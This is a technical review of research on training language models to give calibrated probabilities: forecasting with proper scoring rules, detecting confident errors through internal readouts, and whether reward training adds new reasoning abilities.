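Forecasting is hard to train even with a correct incentive because the right answer is a probability, which nobody observes. A forecaster who gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election later learns only whether it won. The expected Brier score is best at the true probability, but training uses scores on individual events, where an exaggerated forecast often scores better than the true probability.

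### How much one outcome reveals

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

| Forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The forecast of 1.0 earns 0.09 less on average, but it earns more 70% of the time. Over a series of such events, it gains 0.09 whenever one happens and loses 0.51 whenever one doesn't, so it is ahead only if more than 85% of them happen. The probability of that is about 15% after 10 events and 3% after 30.

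Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the true chance is p and a forecast is wrong by d, the forecast loses d² on average compared with the truth, but the loss varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). The average loss is twice its standard error once the number of events reaches

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.7, this gives about 37 events for a forecast of 1.0, 336 for 0.8 and 1,344 for 0.75. The events must be independent. Sampling more forecasts of the same event doesn't help, because they all share its outcome.

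Despite this noise, the Brier reward on average pushes a forecast q towards the true probability p, at a rate of 2(p − q), and with enough independent events the noise cancels out. Two studies from the summer of 2026 disagree about how well this works in practice.

### Win probabilities in American football

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to state, at each play of a National Football League game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. When the researchers scored each forecast against the result of the game, training failed to produce a calibrated forecaster.

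They give two reasons. One is that a single result is a noisy target, so the reward pulls the forecasts towards whichever result occurred. Football makes this worse because a game has more than a hundred plays but only one result. A model that trains on 1,500 plays from 10 games has only 10 independent results to learn from. Conventional win-probability models have the same problem. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) used simulated data to show how hard it is to fit them to outcomes this noisy and correlated.

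The other reason is that training made the model's written reasoning incoherent. A policy gradient gives the reasoning the same advantage as the forecast that follows it. Suppose a model argues that a team is too far behind to recover, then states a 90% chance of winning, and the team wins. The update makes both the number and the argument that contradicts it more likely. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalize what happened instead of reasoning from the evidence available before the event.

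Singh and colleagues replaced the result of the game as the training target with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar state. If teams won 35 of 50 such games, the target is 0.7 however the current game ended, and its variance is 50 times smaller than that of a single result. They also did not apply the policy gradient to reasoning tokens, either having the model forecast without reasoning or masking those tokens during updates.

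With these changes, a model with 7 billion weights that forecast without reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model with no training on the task. Masking preserved the reasoning that led to the forecast.

However, the frontier model and a simple table-based estimator both matched the trained model's Brier score, so training had not taught the model to separate likely wins from likely losses any better than a table can. The new target may even prevent it from learning to do so. If a group of similar states includes games with true win chances of 0.6 and 0.8, the target is about 0.7 for all of them. Further training on that target can't teach the model to tell these games apart, though training on single game results could, given enough games.

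Past win rates also require many comparable cases, which don't exist for a question such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March. Developers who can restart an environment from the same position have another way to avoid relying on single outcomes. *Bongard* (2026), a paper on fast decision models, describes trying every legal action from one position and labelling each action with a distribution of outcomes.

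### Five scoring rules on news questions

Single outcomes worked much better in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, a study of news events by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026). They wrote yes-or-no questions about events between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, received summaries of news from before the forecast date, wrote its reasoning and gave a probability.

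The researchers trained five copies of the model, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule as the reward. They used GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards, and sampled eight forecasts per question. In the table, lower is better except for AUROC, which here measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't.

| Reward | Where its pull is strongest | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
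|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | Near 0 and 1 | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | Equal everywhere | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | Around 50%, mildly | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | Around 12.5% | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | Around 50%, sharply | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved calibration and the Brier score. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and forecasting 28.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model was 0.018 better than that constant forecast, and the best trained models were 0.039 better.

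Much of the gain came from reducing bias, the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low overall. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split the improvement in the Brier score into less bias, more information about the outcomes, and less random noise. For the model trained on the log score, these parts were 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6% of the untrained model's Brier score. For the model trained on the Brier score, they were 5.8%, 3.7% and 0.4%. It makes sense for bias to account for a large share when each event gives one noisy outcome, because every training question helps to correct the overall level but only a few bear on any particular kind of event.

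### Why rules with the same optimum train different forecasters

For any smooth proper scoring rule, the expected reward changes with the forecast q at a rate of

w(q) × (p − q)

where w is a positive weight that depends on the rule. The rate is zero at q = p under every rule, so they all have the same optimum, but the strength of the pull towards it differs. For the Brier score, w is always 2. For the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. For Beta(8,8) it is about 1,300 times smaller at 10% than at 50%.

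Suppose an event has a 2% chance and a model states 0.1%. Under the log score, this error raises the average penalty by 0.041, twice as much as stating 60% for an event with a 50% chance. Under the Brier score, it raises the average penalty by only about 0.0004, 28 times less than stating 60% for the 50% event. Training on the Brier score therefore gives a model much less incentive to get small probabilities right.

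These differences might not matter with unlimited training. But each run lasted 200 steps of 32 questions, too few to use every training question once, so a rule that corrects errors only weakly could leave them in place. That would explain why Beta(8,8), which hardly corrects low forecasts, barely improved calibration on a dataset where most events didn't happen.

The differences between the better rules are less certain, because the main comparison had only one run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds, both averaged an AUROC of 0.740, so the Brier reward's advantage on that measure disappeared. The log reward kept a lower average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run was less well calibrated than the Brier reward's best. Average output length also ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical rule to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so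 the runs didn't use equal amounts of computation.

### Other forecasters trained on outcomes

The news study followed earlier successes with the same kind of training. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions, with safeguards to keep learning stable. The best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger frontier models of the time. Its simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket returned 10%. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) then trained Qwen3-32B on resolved events, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error.

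*AlphaBet* trains a model to search for its own evidence as well as to forecast. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket, each at several dates, using only news available by then. Each forecast received a Brier reward when the event was resolved. Many questions had more than two options, so the Brier score here adds the squared errors across all options and can reach 2.

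On 230 later events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Training on one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668, so the extra dates helped, especially for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, although they added no new outcomes.

To find the source of the gain, the researchers saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and had several models forecast from each set. Every model had a better Brier score with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It was still 0.035 better with no articles, so more than half of that advantage didn't depend on interpreting evidence.

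OpenForecaster, another method that trains on outcomes, had mixed results with the same base model. The Brier score rose to 0.765 on these events but fell from 0.612 to 0.583 on a second benchmark, FutureX. OpenForecaster trains on articles already collected by someone else, and at test time its model made fewer tool calls than the untrained model (8.3 per forecast against 12.4). The trained model may therefore have learned to report probabilities better while gathering less evidence.

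### Why news questions worked and football didn't

The independence of the outcomes is the most likely explanation, although no experiment has isolated it. Thousands of news questions provide many separate outcomes, even if some depend on the same war or tariff dispute. AlphaBet's results suggest that some sharing of outcomes between forecasts is harmless, but AlphaBet used about four forecasts per event, far fewer than the plays in a football game. Training on one play from each of many games would show how much the shared outcomes matter.

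The number of samples per question is a less likely cause, because eight were enough for the news questions and more samples can't reduce the noise in a single outcome. The algorithm matters more. AlphaBet and the news study both left out the division by the spread of rewards, and AlphaBet's forecasts got worse when the researchers put it back. Training a football model with the division would add that distortion to the noise.

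The two studies also set different standards for success. GPT-OSS-120B began with an ECE of 0.110, which left a large general error to correct. As a forecast approaches the true probability, the average push 2(p − q) shrinks towards zero, but the noise around it does not. Matching a betting market is therefore much harder than improving on an untrained model.

The news study also does not show whether this kind of training degrades reasoning. Turtel and colleagues scored only the final probabilities, so the reasoning could have deteriorated without affecting their results.

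### Biases that remain

A forecast close to the average is right when there is little evidence. Hedging is a bias when a model's forecasts are consistently closer to the average than the true probabilities. Evidence on whether training on outcomes removes this bias is limited. In *inkling-calibration*, a small pilot on poker hands, training on the Brier score didn't stop a model from giving win probabilities too close to the average. Noisy outcomes are an unlikely cause because a solver program supplied the correct values, but a longer run might have worked.

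The probabilities of rare events are hard to learn because many similar questions can pass without one happening. If 100 independent events each have a 2% chance, there is a 13% chance that none of them happens, and lower forecasts then earn more reward on every question. The log score is meant to counter this by severely penalizing low forecasts when an event does happen. Turtel and colleagues capped this penalty at 6.9 by counting any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so a forecast of zero earns the same reward as a forecast of 0.1%.

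Scoring questions one at a time also does little to discourage contradictions directly. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of losing. Changing both forecasts to 50% would improve the total Brier score from 0.52 to 0.50 whoever wins. The improvement is small because the change would raise the reward on one question and lower it on the other. A developer could penalize such contradictions directly, without waiting for the election.

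De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. More complicated relationships between events may still be difficult for them. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters, but the new benchmark was not ready. Training on these questions is also slower, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true.

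Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of Alexander's examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss is weak evidence of a systematic error, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though weaker than the same number of independent misses would be, because a single unexpected acceleration can affect many forecasts at once.

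### AI forecasters and people

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on standard questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares these systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026, the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions each group answered.

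On August 20, a bot led the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, with 661 points to the best person's 621. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as an example of AI forecasters matching or beating the best people.

Metaculus also directly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest result. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

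| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), so the result doesn't show which team was better. Individually, the professionals still did better, taking the top four places and six of the top ten.

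These rankings show that AI systems can forecast one-time events well, but not how much of that ability comes from reward training. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. But combining more forecasters doesn't guarantee a better result. A team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals.

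## Confident errors that a model cannot detect in itself

A model can lower its confidence in a wrong answer only if its internal state differs from when it answers correctly. Some errors may produce no such difference. If pretraining text repeats a misconception often enough, a model may state it as readily and consistently as it states a fact.

### When errors look like right answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with equal consistency. It gets 900 right, and the other 100 answers are fixed misconceptions that it would repeat every time. If the model has no other way to tell the two groups apart, it has to state the same confidence for all 1,000. Any strictly proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for stating 0.9, the share of answers that are right, which makes the model perfectly calibrated. Yet all 100 errors carry 90% confidence, and the AUROC is 0.5. Further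 training on the same reward cannot improve the confidence, because the reward is already as high as the model's information allows.

The correct confidence also depends on the mix of questions. On a new topic where 30% of the model's answers are misconceptions, its answers are just as consistent as before, so it still states 0.9 even though it is right only 70% of the time. To state 0.7, it would have to detect that the topic is different and have learned that it does worse on such topics.

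### Training models to predict their own accuracy

How close real models come to this situation depends on what they learn when they are trained to judge themselves. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

The five datasets were variants of three collections. MMLU-Pro has exam questions in 14 subjects, and the researchers used one version with 4 options and another with 10. MedMCQA has medical exam questions with 4 options. The third collection had arithmetic problems, such as 48,213 × 87, with either 4 or 10 options. No topic appeared in both the training set and the test set. The test topics included philosophy and history for MMLU-Pro, ophthalmology for MedMCQA, and multiplication by a single digit for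 arithmetic.

The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read off the probability of each option. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the right option, and answer consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. For example, a model that gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is the same in both cases.

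To obtain a confidence, the researchers added a linear readout that turns the model's final internal activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the readout and a small set of extra weights in the model to minimize the squared difference between that number and the model's accuracy. This incentive is correct and avoids several obstacles of reward training. No policy gradient distorted it, and the target was an exact probability rather than a single noisy outcome.

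Before training, the researchers asked each model to write its chance of being right as a percentage. On the test topics, these percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the readout's correlation with accuracy was 0.73. The two figures come from different ways of eliciting confidence, so the gap between them does not cleanly measure what training added. The untrained models may already have held some of this information in a form that a readout could have found but the written percentages did not express.

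### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

The readout had mostly learned to predict consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test questions, its correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence estimates were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The estimates also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

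We would expect this from the misconception example. If a predictor can detect only consistency, it should output about 25% when the four options are equally likely. Its output should rise as the probability concentrates on one option, because concentrated answers are usually right, so it never has a reason to output 1%.

The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected this was because single-digit multiplication is much more similar to the other arithmetic problems than philosophy is to physics, so they tested every trained model on all five test sets. The table shows confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative number means confidence followed consistency more closely.

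| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five test sets | −0.13 |

Models tracked accuracy on arithmetic only if they had trained on similar problems. The last row includes arithmetic, so the subject alone does not make accuracy easier to predict.

The researchers then measured how similar each test question was to the training data. A separate embedding model converted each question and its options into a list of 1,024 numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers calculated each test question's average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists) from the 100 nearest training questions. After averaging over all models and runs, they checked whether confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency for 38,581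 test questions and each of the five training sets.

Confidence was closer to accuracy on questions near the training data and closer to consistency on distant ones. The correlation between distance and this difference was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Some of that may reflect subject matter instead of distance, because the arithmetic problems are very similar to one another and unlike everything else in the study. The distance measure also relies on a single embedding model.

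Confidence began to track consistency early in training, and the correlation then stayed fairly stable. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence on the training questions later came to match accuracy almost perfectly, while confidence on the test topics continued to follow consistency. The models had learned which training questions they got wrong, but this didn't help them with new topics. On arithmetic, confidence mainly tracked accuracy within a few steps, on both the training and test problems.

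Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the readout halfway through the network, in case the original readout had simply copied consistency from the end, where the activations directly determine the option probabilities. Confidence still tracked consistency as closely as before on the exam questions. However, the accuracy tracking on arithmetic nearly vanished, with the difference between the two correlations falling from 0.27 to 0.02.

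A similar reliance on consistency may contribute to the calibration errors that remained on unfamiliar datasets after RLCR. Some evidence also suggests that written confidence behaves like the readout. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models could either commit to an answer or opt out, and their reported confidence matched that choice better than it matched whether the answer was right.

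Consistency across sampled answers is still a useful stand-in when nothing better is available, although it can't reveal an error that every sample repeats. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an on-device Apple language model whose stated confidence averages about 99%. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC 0.19 higher than the best signal from a single answer on trivia questions, and 0.11 higher on grade-school mathematics.

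Larger models may not make fewer of those errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as that answer. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the total.

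### Whether such errors are undetectable from inside

Yax and colleagues suggest that highly consistent errors "may not be detectable from the inside". They argue that training text contains false claims, so a model may be as sure of a falsehood as of a fact, and its internal activity may look similar in both cases.

Their experiment cannot establish this, partly because the readout made its prediction before the model had answered. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that the internal signal of correctness was strongest at the answer tokens. For one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a readout at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on mathematics, compared with 0.85 and 0.92 at the answer tokens. A readout taken before the answer therefore misses some of the evidence.

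Tan, Sun and colleagues tested consistent errors directly in four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They compared several methods of separating correct answers from consistent errors and from inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two datasets.

| Method | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
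| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Internal readout, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Internal readout, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

As expected, agreement among samples did no better than chance at telling consistent errors from right answers. The internal readouts did much better than chance on the same answers, even when trained on the other dataset. So the models' activations differed between right answers and many consistent errors, and consistency can't explain the difference, because agreement would then have beaten chance too.

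Sometimes a score computed from a model's activations even ranks the right answer above the one the model gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair right answers to a question with wrong ones, and define a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations ranks the answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The internal score measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best output-based score, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

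One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma answered "BMW" quite consistently, with a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.01 for "Volvo". But the internal readout gave "BMW" a score of only 0.02 and ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

Such knowledge may be very hard to bring out through reward training. For 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right, yet the readout ranked the right answer above every wrong one. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 3% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples, the number that RLCR drew for each question, so an accuracy reward would rarely reinforce it. A scoring-rule reward could still teach the model to state low confidence in "BMW", since the model would only need to use the internal signal when it writes its confidence.

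*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives another example, using two readouts from inside the network. One predicted the model's own answer to an arithmetic problem such as addition, and the other predicted the correct answer. When the two disagreed, the model had probably made a mistake. Arithmetic may be a favorable case because an arithmetic question, unlike one about someone's birthplace, contains everything needed to work out the answer.

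### What the internal signal responds to

A readout can predict a model's errors without detecting anything specific to that model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained readouts to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of a different model reading the same question. The other model's activations usually worked about as well. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that a question is difficult for one model also helps predict whether another will answer it correctly.

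The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on mathematical ones. Models therefore have some private information about their own recall, but much of what a readout picks up is how hard the question is. This resembles the accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues found, which an outside observer could also learn by watching the model answer similar questions.

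Private information about recall can also be misleading, because a model may recall something that is strongly associated with the subject but wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name in training text. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. A large change meant that the error depended on learned associations with the subject.

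Llama-3-8B made 1,406 errors of association and gave 3,506 right answers. If it couldn't distinguish the two groups, its best confidence for both would be about 0.71. The best internal readout separated them slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69. For errors that didn't depend on associations, which are closer to blind guesses, the AUROC was 0.93. After being trained to decline questions, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to guesses but only 33% of those that led to errors of association, even when it was trained on examples of the type being tested.

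Errors of association were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular. A user who trusts the model more on well-known subjects could therefore miss many of these errors.

A model's own judgment of its answers may be the signal that carries over best from one subject to another. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models judge whether their own answers were correct, then compared right answers that a model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed, such as 14 × 14 = 197. Lu trained a simple readout to recognize right answers in mathematics and tested it on questions about films, and also did the reverse. In all eight comparisons, the readout ranked the endorsed errors above the rejected right answers.

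The answers were selected because the model had judged them wrongly, so any readout that relies on the same clues as the model's judgment will do badly on them. The readouts were also simple differences between average activations, and a more flexible one might do better. But the result shows that a readout can transfer well to new subjects without detecting truth.

Detecting a problem is also different from predicting a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a readout detected almost perfectly when a model's input text had been corrupted, but its detections did not predict whether the model's final answer was wrong.

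Models can still reject some of their own mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) had a model judge whether answers were correct and measured its sensitivity by d′, which is zero if the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The value was 1.78 for the model's own errors, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A model's own errors are especially hard for it to catch because they tend to be the wrong answers it finds most plausible.

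Readouts detected an internal trace of consistent errors in models about the same size as those in the Yax study, although the trace was weaker than for other errors. Calling consistent errors undetectable is therefore too strong if it means that they leave no internal trace. It is much less certain whether training can make a model use that trace on unfamiliar subjects. The readouts in *Inside-Out* learned from other questions about the same four relations they were tested on (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), which gave them an advantage. Orgad and colleagues found that readouts transferred between tasks that require similar skills, but that transfer between other tasks rarely improved on the output probabilities.

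These internal comparisons all used fairly small models, so it is unclear how much of the trace remains in frontier systems. A larger model might have better information about its own recall, or its misconceptions might be more firmly established.

### Reasoning, retrieval and tools

Yax and colleagues tested answers given without written reasoning, but reasoning can change which answers a model can find. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. A model may be able to answer only some questions about a fact. For example, it may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

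GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Many errors in quick answers are therefore failures of recall rather than fixed misconceptions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways reasoning helps even with simple factual questions. The extra tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

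Reasoning could also reveal a possible error, if the model answers differently after thinking than it does directly. This is less likely to help when the model has learned something false, because its reasoning draws on the same memory. Reasoning may even make the error harder to detect. Yaldiz and colleagues found that once a model had reasoned its way to an option, it gave that option a probability close to 1.

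Retrieval can add information that the model lacks. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 100 misconceptions, a search contradicts 80 of the misconceptions and, because some pages are unreliable, 45 of the 900 right answers. Of the 125 contradicted answers, 36% are right, and of the other 875, about 98% are right. A model that states these two confidences instead of 0.9 for every answer lowers its Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.05. If the pages repeat the misconceptions as often as they repeat the facts, the search doesn't help distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and the best confidence is still 0.9.

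The benefit also depends on the model treating a contradiction as evidence. In tests by Xuan and colleagues, a model trained to search became more confident in its wrong answers. A scoring-rule reward can help here, because the text the model reads shows whether a page supports or contradicts its answer. For calculations, running code can be a more reliable check, since the result does not depend on what the model remembers. The result will still be wrong if the model has misunderstood the problem.

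A second model is another source of outside information, because different models often have different misconceptions. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan, Sun and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the first one's answers. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a readout from its own activations had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a readout from Llama-3.1-70B. Combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.88.

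## Reasoning errors that a reward on final answers leaves in place

Most models trained with the accuracy reward write out their reasoning before they answer, but the grader checks only the answer. The reward therefore reinforces invalid steps when they lead to the right answer. It has nothing to reinforce on questions for which the model never samples a right answer.

### When every sampled answer is wrong

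GRPO teaches the model nothing about a question when every answer in the group is wrong. If a single sample has a chance s of being right, the chance that a group of G samples includes at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − s)ᴳ

If a model answers a question correctly with probability s, the chance that a group of 8 sampled answers includes at least one correct answer is 57% when s is 10%, 7.7% when s is 1% and 0.8% when s is 0.1%. At 0.1%, only about one group in 125 contains a correct answer to reinforce, so a model that sees each training question a few times will probably never learn from such a question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model most needs new methods on these questions.

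A scoring-rule reward changes this a little, because wrong answers no longer all receive the same reward. Under RLCR, a wrong answer receives −0.04 at 20% confidence and −0.64 at 80%. From a group of wrong answers, the model can therefore learn to lower its confidence, but not to find the right answer.

A model may still become able to solve a question that it has never solved in training. It uses the same weights for every question, so a method it learns on easier questions may raise its chance of solving harder ones. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

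### The dispute over new abilities

The dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, averaged over questions. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k for a large k shows which questions a model can solve given many attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training raises the chance to 80% on five of the questions and lowers it to zero on the other five, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

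*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Reward-trained models scored higher at small k, but the models they started from overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and training with 32 sampled responses per question instead of 8 helped only slightly.

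With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On grade-school mathematics, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too small a sample to support a conclusion about difficult problems. They concluded that reward training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ones.

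*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 samples per question. One was the second version of a model with 1.5 billion weights trained using ProRL, an Nvidia method that continues reward training for much longer than usual to extend what a model can solve. It solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses.

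Training can reduce the share of questions a model solves when given many attempts, but that loss matters little to someone who asks a question once. On a task that involved counting animals' legs, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model only 30%. On a set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

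### Why the results differ

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-weight models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applying reward training at various levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as right only if every step was right, so lucky guesses could not affect the results.

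On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the negative studies. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%.

Reward training also required some relevant pretraining data. When the researchers moved the same arithmetic to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, reward training failed if the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. It worked at 1%, even though the pretraining examples in that setting contained only the simplest problems.

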